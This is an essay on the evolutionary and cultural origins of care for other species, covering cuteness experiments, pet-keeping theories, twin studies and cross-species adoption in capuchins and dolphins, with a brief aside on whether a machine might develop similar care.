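A person can find lambs adorable and still eat lamb, so ratings of cuteness are weak evidence of how people will behave. Sherman, Haidt and Coan (2009) measured behaviour directly in *Viewing Cute Images Increases Behavioral Carefulness*. Their participants played Operation, a children's game in which the player uses tweezers to lift small plastic pieces out of holes without touching the sides. Those who had just seen images of puppies and kittens improved more than those who had seen adult dogs and cats. The researchers suggest that cuteness makes people physically careful, as anyone handling a baby needs to be.

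Scientific American's *Monday Pets* adds that the participants did not grip the tweezers more gently, and questions whether a game that many people remember from childhood is a good measure. However, the result has held up in similar tasks. *The Power of Kawaii* (Nittono, Fukushima and colleagues, 2012) found that students' scores on a dexterity task rose by 44 per cent after they saw pictures of baby animals and by 12 per cent after pictures of adult ones. Pictures of baby animals also improved performance in a visual search, which involves no delicate handling, so sharper attention may explain the effect better than gentleness.

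Other tests have been less favourable. Yoshikawa and Masaki (2021), in *The Effects of Viewing Cute Pictures on Performance*, reported that seeing baby animals improved college basketball players' free throws only among men, and only when they were not under pressure. Ziv and Fox (2022), in *Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks*, registered their predictions in advance and tested 98 people online. Pictures of baby pets did not affect speed or accuracy. However, pressing keys quickly is not much like handling something fragile, and the participants rated the baby pets only a little cuter than the adult ones (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). The study is therefore stronger evidence against a general boost to performance than against an effect on delicate movements.

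None of these tasks required people to give anything up for an animal. Piazza, McLatchie and Olesen (2018), in *Are baby animals less appetizing?*, came closer by examining whether tenderness towards an animal reduces appetite for its meat. The Conversation's *Baby animals really do reduce your appetite for meat say psychologists* describes three studies with 781 American men and women, which tested whether meat becomes less appealing when it comes from a baby animal, even if it looks the same as meat from an adult. Both sexes found the baby animals cute and vulnerable and felt tender towards them. Women also reported less appetite for the meat. The researchers call this a "temporary reduction", in a passage quoted by Inverse's *Psychologists Find That Women Probably Don’t Want to Eat Babies*, and describe the results for men as less conclusive.

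The men's tenderness had little effect on their appetite for meat. Piazza's team had expected this because men tend to feel more positive about meat. If that explanation is right, the men did respond to the cute animal, but their liking for meat was the stronger motive. Even the women only reported their appetite shortly after seeing a picture, which doesn't show that they changed what they ate.

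Some evidence suggests that human infants' looks affect how they are treated over a longer period. Kawaguchi and Waller cite research in which mothers of more attractive babies were more affectionate and playful, while mothers of less attractive ones tended to concentrate on routine care. Premature babies whom nurses rated as more attractive also did better. These are correlations, and a premature baby might look more attractive because it is healthier.

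### The dog's eyebrow

If people treat appealing animals better, their preferences could change how those animals look over many generations. Dogs may be an example. Kaminski and colleagues dissected the heads of dogs and grey wolves for *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019). All the dogs had a small muscle that raises the inner end of the eyebrow, whereas the wolves had at most a few scattered fibres. Living dogs also made the movement more often and more strongly than living wolves. Raising the inner eyebrow makes the eye look larger and resembles a sad person's expression. The team suggested that people had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows, perhaps without realising it, and that this had spread the muscle.

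Evidence from animal shelters supports part of this hypothesis. Kawaguchi and Waller report that the more often dogs make "puppy dog eyes", the sooner they find new homes. This suggests that people today prefer the expression, though the more expressive dogs could also have been friendlier in other ways.

Later anatomical work suggests that comparing dogs with wolves alone cannot establish that domestication produced the muscle. In 2024 Heather Smith and colleagues described a well-developed form of it in African wild dogs, and other researchers found it in coyotes. Humans never domesticated either species, so human preference cannot explain why they have it. A common ancestor of all these animals may have had the muscle, in which case dogs kept it and grey wolves largely lost it. People might still have helped to preserve it in dogs, or favoured dogs that used it more.

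### What the response misses

In a human family, a big forehead, round cheeks and clumsy movements are good signs that someone needs care. To some extent, they also indicate need in other species. Kawaguchi and Waller describe a study of young birds and reptiles in which people saw more infant-like features in species that depend on their parents than in species that fend for themselves from birth. Those animals did not evolve their looks to please humans, so people were apparently detecting a real difference in need.

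However, needing a parent is different from being able to suffer. A car with large headlights can look infant-like, but it feels nothing. A piglet loses much of its infant shape within months, but nobody would suppose that the grown pig feels less pain. If people responded only to these features, they would stop caring about an animal once it grew up.

People can correct for this by thinking about what an animal feels, but they do so selectively. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* (Prato-Previde, Basso Ricci and Colombo, 2022) reviews evidence that people tend to credit animals with a capacity for suffering when doing so is convenient, and that some meat-eaters deny that the animals they eat can suffer. For the animal analogy, this means that part of human kindness to animals depends on how the weaker party looks and moves, and that part would not protect a weaker party that lacked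 the right appearance.

The preference for infant-like looks sometimes causes suffering. The psychologist John Archer argues that pets benefit by triggering human parental reactions (*Reigning cats and dogs*, 1997), but not every animal with infant-like features benefits. *That brachycephalic look* discusses the infant-like appearance of dogs with short muzzles. Pugs and French bulldogs are popular partly because of this appearance, and many of them struggle to breathe because breeders have made their faces so flat.

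## Whether caring for other species is a by-product or an adaptation

A family that pays for surgery to help its pug breathe is helping an animal that is not a relative and will never return the favour. The usual evolutionary explanations of such sacrifice, kinship and reciprocity, therefore don't seem to apply. The palaeoanthropologist Pat Shipman remarks in Penn State's *New Hypothesis for Human Evolution and Human Nature* (2010) that every mouthful a person gives to another species is one "that your own children do not eat". Researchers disagree about whether caring for other species ever helped people leave descendants, and about how much of this behaviour is inherited.

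### Parental care aimed at the wrong animal

In *Why do people love their pets?* (1997), John Archer argues that pets exploit responses that evolved for relationships between people, above all between parents and children. He classes this as social parasitism, in which one species gains at another's expense, rather than mutualism, in which both gain, or commensalism, in which one gains and the other loses nothing. Dogs and cats have multiplied far beyond their wild ancestors, while their owners have spent time and money that could have gone to children or other relatives. Archer compares pets to a small beetle that lives in ant colonies. Ants recognise one another by a few signals of touch and smell, and the beetle mimics these so well that the ants look after it. He stresses that he means manipulation in the evolutionary sense, which doesn't require the animal to plan anything.

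Archer thinks a baby-like face only starts the relationship. It continues because dogs and cats have moods that people can recognise, because owners talk to them as if they understood, and because pets seem not to judge. Archer cites an American survey of vets in which some owners said they would rather lose their spouse than their pet.

In *Pet keeping*, Archer (2011) gives several reasons why natural selection can leave such a damaging mistake in place. Older adaptations limit what new ones can look like, useful responses can have harmful side effects, and surroundings can change faster than a species adapts. His example is a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick in its nest.

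Care for animals could be a by-product without being harmful. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams calls it "spillover" from the response to infants, and Prato-Previde and colleagues suggest more broadly that it could be a side effect of empathy for humans. James Serpell, who studies relations between people and animals, traces pet-keeping to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts and feelings to other species. On this view, pet-keeping is a by-product of a skill that helped people hunt, because a hunter who can imagine what a deer will do next is more likely to catch it but may also feel sorry for it.

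### Care that paid for itself

Shipman believes closeness to animals was an advantage from early on. Her "animal connection" begins about 2.6 million years ago, when human ancestors started to make sharp stone tools. The tools made them effective predators but put them in competition with other carnivores, so those who watched both their prey and their rivals closely got more meat. As knowledge about animals accumulated, passing it on became more valuable, and Shipman thinks this drove the evolution of language. Much later, people began to rear wild animals and eventually domesticated them. She thinks people wanted "living tools" that could track game, kill rodents and guard the camp. She doubts they first kept wolves for meat, because wolves eat so much of it themselves. Domestication then favoured people who were good at observing animals, empathising with them and communicating with them.

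Neuroanthropology's *The dog-human connection in evolution*, a sympathetic review of Shipman's paper, questions whether humans' connection with animals drove human evolution. Shipman points out that prehistoric artists painted animals far more often than plants, people or landscapes. The review replies that this may only reflect an imaginative species becoming a predator, and that every successful predator has to learn where its prey is and how to bring it down. Predicting where a wounded antelope will run also requires taking its perspective, but not caring about it. Selection would have favoured that skill for most of the 2.6 million years Shipman covers, but there is a clear reason for it to favour kindness only in the last part, when people reared animals.

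In *Could empathy for animals have been an adaptation in the evolution of Homo sapiens?* (2010), John Bradshaw and Elizabeth Paul suggest that empathy for animals may have helped people to hunt, and later to herd and domesticate them. They also raise the possibility that a girl's care for young animals was an honest (hard-to-fake) signal of how good a mother she would be.

Bradshaw and Paul also question the comparison with cuckoos. They cite evidence that women of childbearing age are especially sensitive to the features of human infants, and suggest that these women may become less attracted to cute animals. If so, their response is more discriminating than that of a bird feeding a cuckoo. But one would also expect this if care for animals were a by-product that selection had reduced at the age when it would do the most harm.

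In a later article for The Conversation, Bradshaw describes how affection could have made domestication possible. Early farmers could not reliably stop their tame animals from breeding with wild ones, which would have diluted the genes for tameness. In a famine they would also have been tempted to eat their breeding stock. If some families kept animals at home as pets and refused to eat them, the tame lines would have survived. Groups that included such people would have outcompeted groups that still had to hunt for meat. Selection could plausibly have spread a fondness for animals in this way, but only if some people were already fond of them, and that original fondness could have been a by-product.

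### Care learned from other people

The psychologist Harold Herzog argues that people mostly learn to keep pets by copying one another. *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping* (2014) draws on records of 52 million pedigree puppies registered with the American Kennel Club. Annual registrations of Irish setters rose from 2,526 in 1961 to 61,549 in 1974, then fell to 7 per cent of that peak over the next ten years. Disney re-released *101 Dalmatians* in 1985, and over the next eight years annual registrations of Dalmatians rose from 8,170 to 42,816. Most changes in popularity were less dramatic and fitted a model in which people copy other people's choices. Owners did not seem to be choosing the best dogs, since breeds that behaved better or lived longer were no more popular, and popular breeds tended to have more inherited disorders.

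These figures are good evidence that people copy one another's choice of breed, but weaker evidence about why people want a dog at all, since somebody who replaces an Irish setter with a Rottweiler wanted a dog in both cases. Herzog's historical examples are more useful on that question. Ordinary people in Britain and America took up pet-keeping only in the last 200 years. In the 1960s, Japanese department stores started a craze for giant stag and rhinoceros beetles, which look nothing like babies.

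Herzog borrows a comparison from Paul, who likened pet-keeping to eating cheesecake. Only some cultures make cheesecake, and varieties go in and out of fashion, but people enjoy it because they evolved a taste for sugar and fat. Similarly, parental feelings could explain why people enjoy having a pet, while culture explains who has one and what kind they have. Herzog does not claim that people are born indifferent to animals, so his view is compatible with a modest version of the by-product account. He objects to the claim that inherited tendencies can explain pet-keeping without culture.

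The table sets out what one would expect if each account were the main explanation.

| | By-product of parental care | Adaptation | Social learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals people prefer | Those that look or act like infants | Those that were useful to keep or study | Those that other people keep |
| Pattern across societies | Widespread, unless custom or hardship suppresses it | Strongest where people have long depended on animals | Patchy, with rapid changes |
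| Effect on the keeper's number of surviving children | None, or a loss | A gain, at least in the past | No particular effect |

### Pets in sixty societies

Shipman calls the animal connection universal. Sun Journal's *Why do we love pets?* (2018) discusses a book in which Bradshaw argues that pet-keeping is an intrinsic part of human nature. In The Conversation, however, he accepts that not all societies have a tradition of keeping pets.

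The best-known test, *Human-Pet Dynamics in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Gray and Young, 2011), analysed anthropologists' records of 60 societies. According to Herzog's account of the results, people lived with dogs in 53 of these societies but considered them pets in only 22, and even there they kept them mainly for work. People fed their dogs adequately and let them indoors in seven societies, played with them in three, regularly beat them in 13, and sometimes killed them on purpose in 11. These records may miss some affection, because an anthropologist studying marriage or farming may not have written down that children played with a puppy. But under-reporting is unlikely to account for all of the beatings and killings. Gray and Young concluded that Americans and Europeans are unusual in how much affection and money they give their pets.

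*How Dogs are Used Impacts How They Are Treated*, from the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, describes a study of 124 societies which found that people tend to be closer to their dogs where the dogs do more kinds of work. This variation counts against a strong, universal instinct to love animals. It does less to distinguish the by-product and adaptation accounts, because a by-product can be universal and an adaptation can depend on circumstances. We would expect the same pattern if affection evolved because animals were useful, but it could also arise because people who herd or hunt with a dog spend all day with it, and familiarity strengthens empathy.

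Some peoples who live by hunting raise young wild animals, including species they hunt. Herzog notes that the favoured pets vary among Amazonian groups, with the Matse keeping sloths, the Txicao capybaras and the Ache coatis. In *Pets in the Family* (2012), Serpell and Paul point out that such people have less to spare than wealthy pet owners, which makes their pet-keeping harder to explain as a harmless luxury.

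Suppose a hunter shoots a monkey and takes her infant home to his children. If care for animals is misdirected parental care, we would expect it here, because the infant is small and helpless and clings to whoever holds it. On Shipman's account, the family also learns how monkeys behave, which may help the hunter later. Social learning best explains why another hunter might not bring the infant home. Jared Diamond often saw captured wild animals kept in Amazonia but very rarely in New Guinea, where people also caught animals regularly but often treated them with indifference or cruelty, for example by lowering live bats into embers for amusement. The New Guineans presumably had the same parental instincts as the Amazonians, so instinct alone cannot explain the difference.

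### Twins and genes

Twin studies can test whether people differ in their interest in animals partly because of their genes. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, a greater resemblance between identical twins suggests that genes contribute to the differences.

Fall, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of large genetic influences on dog ownership*, linked the Swedish Twin Registry to national dog registers and analysed 85,542 people. For women, the correlation in the tendency to own a dog was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal ones. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. For women, that estimate is 46 per cent. The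 researchers' preferred model gave 57 per cent for women and 51 per cent for men. It left out shared upbringing because including it did not significantly improve the fit. A model that included it gave 50 and 48 per cent, with wide margins of error. A smaller study of American men estimated the heritability of how often they played with pets at 37 per cent.

Bradshaw suggests that genetic differences between people reflect a past in which only some groups thrived through their rapport with animals. Fall and colleagues are more cautious about treating the heritability figures as evidence of an adaptation. Strong selection tends to spread a successful gene variant until everyone has it, which leaves little genetic variation and so low heritability. The genes involved may also have nothing to do with dogs specifically. They might, for example, make people more sociable or fonder of the outdoors.

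Nobody has yet identified the genes that influence dog ownership, so researchers cannot check them for signs of past selection. Gong, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of dog ownership*, searched the DNA of 97,552 people of European ancestry and found no variant that met the usual standard of evidence, though many genes with tiny effects would be hard to detect. Common variants together accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in dog ownership in the Swedish twin samples. When the team added people from other studies, the estimate fell to about 2 per cent, with a margin of error that included zero. The fall may partly reflect how ownership was measured, since some of those studies asked whether there was a dog in the home, whereas the twin data recorded who had registered it.

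### Benefits and costs

Supporters of the adaptation account sometimes argue that pets improve their owners' health. In 1980 researchers reported that heart attack patients who owned pets were more likely to be alive a year later. *Furry Friends* (McConnell, Folmsbee and Aldstadt, 2025) reviews the benefits of companion animals for well-being. Herzog, however, cites studies in which owners had more depression, anxiety and insomnia than people without pets, and notes that dogs bite about 4.5 million Americans a year. Fall and her colleagues found that Swedish dog owners lived longer, but other large studies found no such difference. Healthier people may also be more likely to get a dog.

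Even a clear health benefit would not explain how pet-keeping began. Bradshaw points out that a remedy for the stress of city life would have been of little use to hunter-gatherers. Archer wants evidence that owners have more offspring than non-owners, but Herzog found no study of whether living with pets affects reproductive success. The closest he found was a study of courtship, which did not measure how many children people had. A man approached 240 women in a shopping centre and asked for their phone numbers. One in ten agreed when he was alone, and three in ten when he had a dog with him. The dog may have made him seem caring, or just made it easier to start a conversation.

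Archer's claim that pets are parasites needs similar evidence, because it implies that owners leave fewer descendants than they otherwise would. He expects this loss to matter most where food is scarce. But in most of the societies that Gray and Young examined, people fed their dogs poorly and got work out of them, so the dogs may have done their owners little harm or even benefited them. People who buy their dogs birthday presents can usually afford to feed their children as well. Pets therefore resemble cuckoos more in how they trigger care than in the harm they do. A young cuckoo commonly destroys the host's own brood, and few pets do comparable harm.

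### What would tell the accounts apart

Genetics offers the best prospect of a direct test. Fall and colleagues mention the gene variant that lets many adults digest milk, which helped cattle-keeping peoples survive and so spread among them. If fondness for animals spread in a similar way, variants that promote it should be more common in populations that have depended heavily on dogs or livestock, and ancient DNA should show them increasing after domestication. Fall and colleagues propose comparisons of this kind, but researchers would first have to find the variants. Even a positive result would cover only the period since domestication. The firm archaeological evidence for dogs is about 15,000 years old, and claims of dogs 30,000 years ago are controversial.

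Researchers could also compare the number of surviving children between people who rear animals and people who don't, in societies that still live by hunting or herding. They would have to control for food supply, because families with more food can feed more children and more animals. A benefit today would not prove that the trait evolved for that benefit, since a by-product can become useful later.

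The evidence from the earlier period may never be good enough to settle the question. Cut marks on bones show that people butchered animals, and paintings show that they were interested in them, but neither can show whether people felt sorry for them. Serpell and Paul conclude that few firm conclusions are possible about whether pet-keeping was adaptive. The by-product account needs the fewest assumptions, because humans must have had strong parental responses before they had pets, and those responses demonstrably extend to animals. Selection may since have strengthened this tendency among people who lived with domestic animals. Culture clearly has a large influence on whether people act on the tendency, and towards which species.

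### What another mind would need

If human care for animals is a by-product, another mind could develop something like it without any history of benefiting from weaker species. It would need a motive to care for certain individuals and a way of recognising them that was loose enough to include others. Selection can easily leave parents with a system this loose, because a parent who ignores its own baby loses far more than one who occasionally cuddles a puppy. Other animals with strong parental care should then make similar mistakes, at least when food is plentiful. Herzog reports that lasting attachments between species occur in homes, zoos and wildlife parks, where people provide the food, but are rare in the wild.

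By the same reasoning, if developers managed to give a machine real concern for its users, that concern might extend to people it was never trained to serve. But this spillover depends on the concern being imprecisely targeted. Training that corrected every misplaced act of care would remove the spillover, and a machine that was better than humans at telling its intended beneficiaries from everyone else might show less of it.

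If care for animals is instead an adaptation, the requirements are stricter, because another mind would need a past in which looking after a different kind of being brought some reward. Humans benefited from dogs that guarded the camp and sheep that provided wool. A machine far more capable than humans might gain nothing comparable from looking after people, although developers could artificially reward it for doing so. The motive can outlast the benefits for which it evolved, just as people still like sugar where it harms them.

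In Herzog's account, pet-keeping required parental feelings, but people also had to learn from others which animals to care for and how. A machine trained on human text could learn these customs, though the same text also describes cruel ones.

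## Helping and adoption between species among other animals

If human care for other species is a by-product of parental care, other animals that look after their young should sometimes care for other species too. Pat Shipman, who sees the bond with animals as distinctively human, thinks they rarely do so in the wild. According to WHYY's *Working with animals for our mutual survival*, her research found only one case of a wild animal taking in a member of another species. She attributed all the other cases to human influence, including that of Koko, a captive gorilla who used sign language and had a pet kitten.

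Shipman made this claim in 2010, and researchers have documented more cases since. In *Heterospecific social behavior in primates*, Grueter, Roncin and colleagues (2026) collected 427 reports of primates interacting socially with other nonhuman species, at least 310 of them in the wild. Most of the interactions were friendly, and the most common kinds were play and grooming. But nearly all were short-lived, as the primatologist Cédric Sueur stresses in Smithsonian Magazine's *Do monkeys keep pets*. Lasting care is much rarer. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review of peaceful contact between animal groups, lists only two adoptions across genera, the level of classification above species. Shipman was therefore roughly right about adoption, though friendly contact between wild animals of different species is fairly common.

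### A marmoset and a melon-headed whale

On 3 March 2004, a female capuchin monkey in north-eastern Brazil arrived at a feeding site with an infant marmoset clinging to her. *Cross-Genus Adoption of a Marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) by Wild Capuchin Monkeys* (Izar, Verderane and colleagues, 2006) describes the next 14 months. Nobody knows where the marmoset came from. The first female, Chiquinha, carried it until July, around the time she became pregnant, and then another female, Dendê, took over. An adult marmoset weighs about a tenth as much as an adult capuchin, and the young capuchins held back their strength when they played with it.

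In 42 hours with the group in January 2005, the team found that the marmoset and a capuchin of about the same age received similar amounts of maternal care. Dendê fetched the marmoset when it fell behind and called insistently, or when other capuchins gave alarm calls. However, the marmoset could not leap as far between trees as the capuchins could, and once the group apparently left it alone for five hours. It arrived at the feeding site by itself on three days in late April. Nobody saw the marmoset, by then almost adult, after 3 May.

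This may well be the one wild case that Shipman accepted, but people had some influence on it by feeding the group every day. Izar and colleagues suggest that the extra food made the capuchins less sensitive to the demands of adoption and helped the marmoset survive. They do not know how much of the capuchins' diet this food made up, but it accounted for less than 5 per cent of their foraging activity in January 2005. The adoption is more surprising because capuchins in other regions eat smaller monkeys, including a close relative of this marmoset.

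The second adoption took place at Rangiroa, an atoll in French Polynesia, where researchers in 2014 saw a bottlenose dolphin caring for two calves. One was presumably her own daughter. The other was a male about a month old with a short, blunt beak, and the scientists eventually identified him as a melon-headed whale, a kind of dolphin despite its name (Tennenhouse, 2019). Bottlenose mothers normally raise one calf at a time, and National Geographic reports that the newcomer repeatedly shoved the daughter out of her place under the mother's belly. He also learned to behave like a bottlenose and socialised with other young dolphins.

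The dolphin's daughter later disappeared, but the dolphin went on caring for the whale calf she had adopted. Their relationship lasted more than three years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Document First Known Case of Dolphin Mom Adopting Whale Calf*. Competition with him for milk and protection could have harmed the daughter, but nobody has established that he caused her disappearance. The whale calf's fate is also unknown. He suffered injuries, and Pamela Carzon, who led the study, told Picher-Labrie (2019) that nobody had seen him since his release.

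### Why a mother might raise the wrong infant

The adopted infants were unrelated to their foster mothers and unlikely to help them in return. The primatologist Dario Maestripieri, whom Izar and colleagues cite, argues that when a female primate adopts an unrelated infant, mechanisms that evolved to bond mothers to their own young are misdirected. The capuchin case fits this explanation well. Capuchins of all ages take a strong interest in infants, and Izar has seen wild ones attracted to the infants of two other kinds of monkey. The marmoset also behaved enough like a capuchin infant for the females' usual care to work. It clung without support and later took pieces of cracked nut from its foster mother's hand.

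The dolphin is harder to explain. Divernet's *How a melonhead became a bottlenose* (2019) says that dolphins regularly "kidnap" calves of other species for short periods, which researchers attribute to females who cannot raise their own. But this mother already had a calf. Carzon, Delfour and colleagues (2019) call her behaviour non-adaptive in *Cross-genus adoptions in delphinids*. In a passage quoted by ZME Science's *Dolphin mom adopts whale calf*, they suggest that her inexperience as a first-time mother and her personality contributed, and that the calf's persistence played a major role. Local conditions may also matter, since Carzon mentioned, when asking other researchers about similar cases, that the Rangiroa dolphins had been seen with other species' calves before.

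Some biologists think that adopting an infant gives a female practice, and that the skills a young female learns by handling other mothers' infants may later help her own offspring survive. This could explain why some females who have not yet given birth carry infants, but it does not fit the adoptions well. Dendê already had a three-year-old, and the dolphin was already raising her own calf. Experienced mothers also adopt within their own species. Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues (2021), in *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group*, describe one female who already had two dependent young and another whose own offspring had grown up and left.

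Grueter and colleagues tested one version of the parental explanation, that infant-like features trigger care across species. If this is right, adult primates should be friendly toward young animals more often than toward adults. In the 81 cases where the researchers knew the other animal's age, 44 recipients were adults and 37 were young, which is no clear difference. When the primate was an adult female, 25 recipients were adults and nine were young, the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

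This is evidence against the idea that an infant's looks start most friendly contact between species. It is weaker evidence against the idea that adoption is misdirected parenting, because grooming an adult spider monkey differs from carrying an infant for months. Infants are also harder to approach, since their mothers guard them. The study found that adult males' odds of being friendly rather than abusive were less than a fifth of adult females', which supports the parenting explanation.

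### How cuckoos exploit parental care

Misdirected care can also benefit an animal that has evolved to attract it. A common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs or chicks out of the nest. The warblers then feed it until it is several times their size. They respond to a few signals that normally identify their own young, such as an open mouth and begging calls coming from their nest. The cuckoo's rapid calls sound like those of a whole brood, so the warblers bring more food than they would for a single chick of their own.

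A host that loses a whole brood in this way leaves fewer offspring, so selection favours birds that avoid the loss. Some hosts attack adult cuckoos, and many throw out eggs that look wrong. In the 1980s the zoologists Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs into the nests of British birds to test whether egg rejection had evolved in response to cuckoos. Species suitable as hosts often rejected eggs unlike their own, while unsuitable species, such as those that feed their chicks on seeds, rarely did. Cuckoos have in turn evolved eggs that resemble those of their hosts.

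These defences remain imperfect partly because a warbler that rejects every slightly unusual egg will sometimes destroy its own. Where cuckoos are rare, it may lose more offspring this way than it would to cuckoos. The same reasoning could explain why capuchins have no defence against marmosets. Izar and colleagues note that the two species mostly use different habitats in that region and seldom meet, and that carrying such a small animal was probably little burden to the females. A mistake that is rare and does little harm creates hardly any selective pressure for parents to become more discriminating.

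### The howler infants of Jicarón

On the Panamanian island of Jicarón, cameras recorded young male capuchins carrying infant howler monkeys on their backs and bellies. Zoë Goldsborough found the behaviour while studying the footage and at first thought it might be adoption, as she recalls in the Max Planck Society's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers*. She found four infants, nearly always with the same male, whom she named Joker. He carried them for days at a time. Over 15 months, five males carried at least eleven infants.

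The infants were all less than four weeks old, and in some recordings adult howlers called for them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Capuchin monkeys caught on camera abducting baby howler monkeys* reports that the male capuchins did not directly injure the infants but could not give them milk. At least four infants died, according to Popular Science's *Capuchin monkeys kidnap baby howler monkeys, shocking scientists*, and the researchers presume the rest did too.

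An attraction to infants might explain why Joker picked up the first one, but not why four other males in the same population started doing the same within 15 months. Goldsborough and her colleagues (2025) call the behaviour a social tradition that spread from Joker to the others, and the Max Planck Society says the males gained no clear benefit from it. Primates elsewhere also pick up habits involving other species by imitation. At one site in Costa Rica, for instance, white-faced capuchins' grooming of other species was largely confined to current or former members of a single group.

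Conditions on the island may have helped the fashion start. Margaret Crofoot, a member of the team, says in Discover Wildlife's *It looked so wrong* that the capuchins have plenty of free time because they have no predators there and few competitors. She thinks boredom might be enough to explain the behaviour, which is plausible but hard to test with one population. Filming ended in July 2023, and The Leakey Foundation's *Capuchin monkeys develop bizarre fad of abducting baby howlers* reports that the team did not yet know how far the tradition had continued.

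Females can also take an interest in an infant without meeting its needs. Grueter and colleagues retell a 1970 report of three female spider monkeys that took turns carrying a howler infant, which they may have stolen. The females pulled at its limbs to take it from one another, and one rested for half an hour with the infant pinned underneath her while it cried. It died soon afterwards. In Defector's *Can a monkey have a pet*, Grueter says he sees adoption and abduction as parts of a continuum from care to harm, and that an animal may cause harm while trying to socialise or provide care.

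But some encounters are plainly attacks. *Interspecific Infanticide and Infant-Directed Aggression by Spider Monkeys* describes a young male spider monkey in Colombia that chased a female howler monkey in June 2011, grabbed the infant from her back and bit open its abdomen.

### Humpback whales and killer whales

Humpback whales help other species by interfering when killer whales attack. Robert Pitman and colleagues reviewed 115 encounters between humpbacks and killer whales in *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (2017). The killer whales that humpbacks approached were usually attacking or eating prey. In the attacks where humpbacks became involved, 11 per cent of the victims were humpbacks, and the rest belonged to ten other species, mostly seals, sea lions and other whales and dolphins.

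Killer whales also hunt humpback calves, so humpbacks that mobbed any attacking killer whales would often protect their own young. Mobbing means harassing a predator to drive it away, as small birds do to an owl. Pitman and colleagues suggest that humpbacks hear the calls of attacking killer whales and respond before they know what the victim is. An adult humpback is large enough to face little danger, so helping a seal by mistake may do it much less harm than ignoring an attack on a calf. On this account, humpbacks save seals as a by-product of defending calves.

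The rule is a better explanation of why humpbacks arrive than of why they stay. In the Antarctic in 2009, Pitman watched a seal end up on the chest of a humpback that had rolled onto its back near attacking killer whales. When the seal began to slide off, the humpback nudged it back with a flipper. This looks like concern for the seal, though the humpback might also have been treating it as it would a calf. Pitman and colleagues do not rule out altruism, but in biology that means only that the helper is worse off and another animal benefits, whether or not the helper feels anything for it.

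### Looking for concern for the victim

To find evidence of concern, we would have to look at how closely the help fits the other animal's needs. Wrage argues that care can be moral without reflection if empathy motivates it and the carer intentionally meets another's need. She adds that those who receive care can show directly whether it is working. By this standard, Dendê, who went back for the marmoset when it called, is a better candidate than Joker, who kept carrying infants that were starving. But a capuchin mother would also go back for her own infant, so Dendê may have just followed her usual parental routine.

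*The Kindness of Animals*, in Tufts Magazine, recounts a case described by Frans de Waal that is harder to attribute to routine. A starling at Twycross Zoo in England hit a pane of glass and fell, stunned. A bonobo called Kuni picked it up and tried to set it upright, then tossed it, but it only fluttered. She carried it to the top of the tallest tree in her enclosure, opened its wings and threw it again. When it fell, she guarded it from the other bonobos until it recovered and flew off.

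De Waal emphasises that Kuni would not have treated another ape this way. Opening the starling's wings suggests that she understood something about how birds move, which would be a form of perspective-taking. Guarding the bird suggests a motive to protect it. But this was a single event in a zoo, curiosity could explain some of it, and throwing a stunned bird from a high tree could have killed it.

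### How far the records can be trusted

People are more likely to film a monkey cuddling a kitten than a monkey ignoring one. Grueter and colleagues took 303 of their records from the scientific literature, 66 from a survey and 58 from photographs and videos, which they found partly by searching for phrases such as "unusual animal friends". They sent the survey to about 250 researchers, and 37 replied. They warn that their collection probably contains too many striking or human-like interactions, and they don't use it to estimate how often animals of different species befriend one another.

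The records may also be missing harmful encounters, because the team searched the literature for "affiliative or friendly" interactions. The team confirmed 13 deaths from rough or violent handling. Only 26 of the 427 records describe a primate abusing another animal, but that low count doesn't show that abuse is rare.

Even a collection like this shows that lasting care for another species is possible without human culture, since capuchins and a dolphin have both provided it. Capuchins, dolphins and the birds that feed cuckoos all have a system for raising helpless young, so these cases support the view that parental care is sometimes directed at the wrong species. They give no reason to expect such care from a mind that has no comparable system. An attraction to the weak also does not ensure that they benefit. The marmoset survived infancy with foster mothers who could meet its needs, but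 the howler infants starved with males who kept hold of them and had no milk.

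## Which animals people feel for, and which they do not

The wild capuchins and the dolphin that adopted infants of other species each took in a fairly close relative. Human concern reaches much further, but it seems to weaken for more distantly related species. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) measured this decline in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*. Divergence time is how long ago two species last shared a common ancestor, which is about 6.7 million years for humans and chimpanzees and about 1.5 billion years for humans and plants.

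### Fifty-two species, two at a time

In late 2018, 3,509 people took an online test by Miralles and colleagues. Each saw 22 pairs of photographs from a set of 52 species: 47 animals (including humans), four plants and a fungus. The software randomly assigned each person to choose either the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand, or the one they would save first if both were in danger of death. Miralles and colleagues call the first measure empathy and the second compassion. Empathy here means understanding, and the measure records how well people think they understand an animal, which may differ from how well they do.

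To keep other influences out of the test, the team used only pictures of adult animals, because infant features attract care by themselves. They left out domestic species, which people have bred partly to their own taste, and some famous animals. For example, they used the beluga whale instead of the bottlenose dolphin. They analysed the answers of 2,347 European adults who responded consistently when shown the same pairs again.

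A species' score is the proportion of its pairings in which people chose it. Empathy scores ranged from 0.91 for the orangutan to 0.12 for rockweed, a seaweed, and compassion scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.08. Both scores fell as divergence time increased, then levelled off. The plateau began at about 611 million years for empathy (95 per cent confidence interval 518 to 703 million) and about 565 million years for compassion (413 to 797 million).

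The empathy and compassion scores had a correlation of 0.87 across species, so people tend to want to save the species whose feelings other people think they understand. This cannot be because individuals wanted their answers to match, since different people answered the two questions. However, compassion fell more slowly with distance than empathy did, and only compassion depended on participants' diet. Several participants told the team they found it uncomfortable to choose which animal would die.

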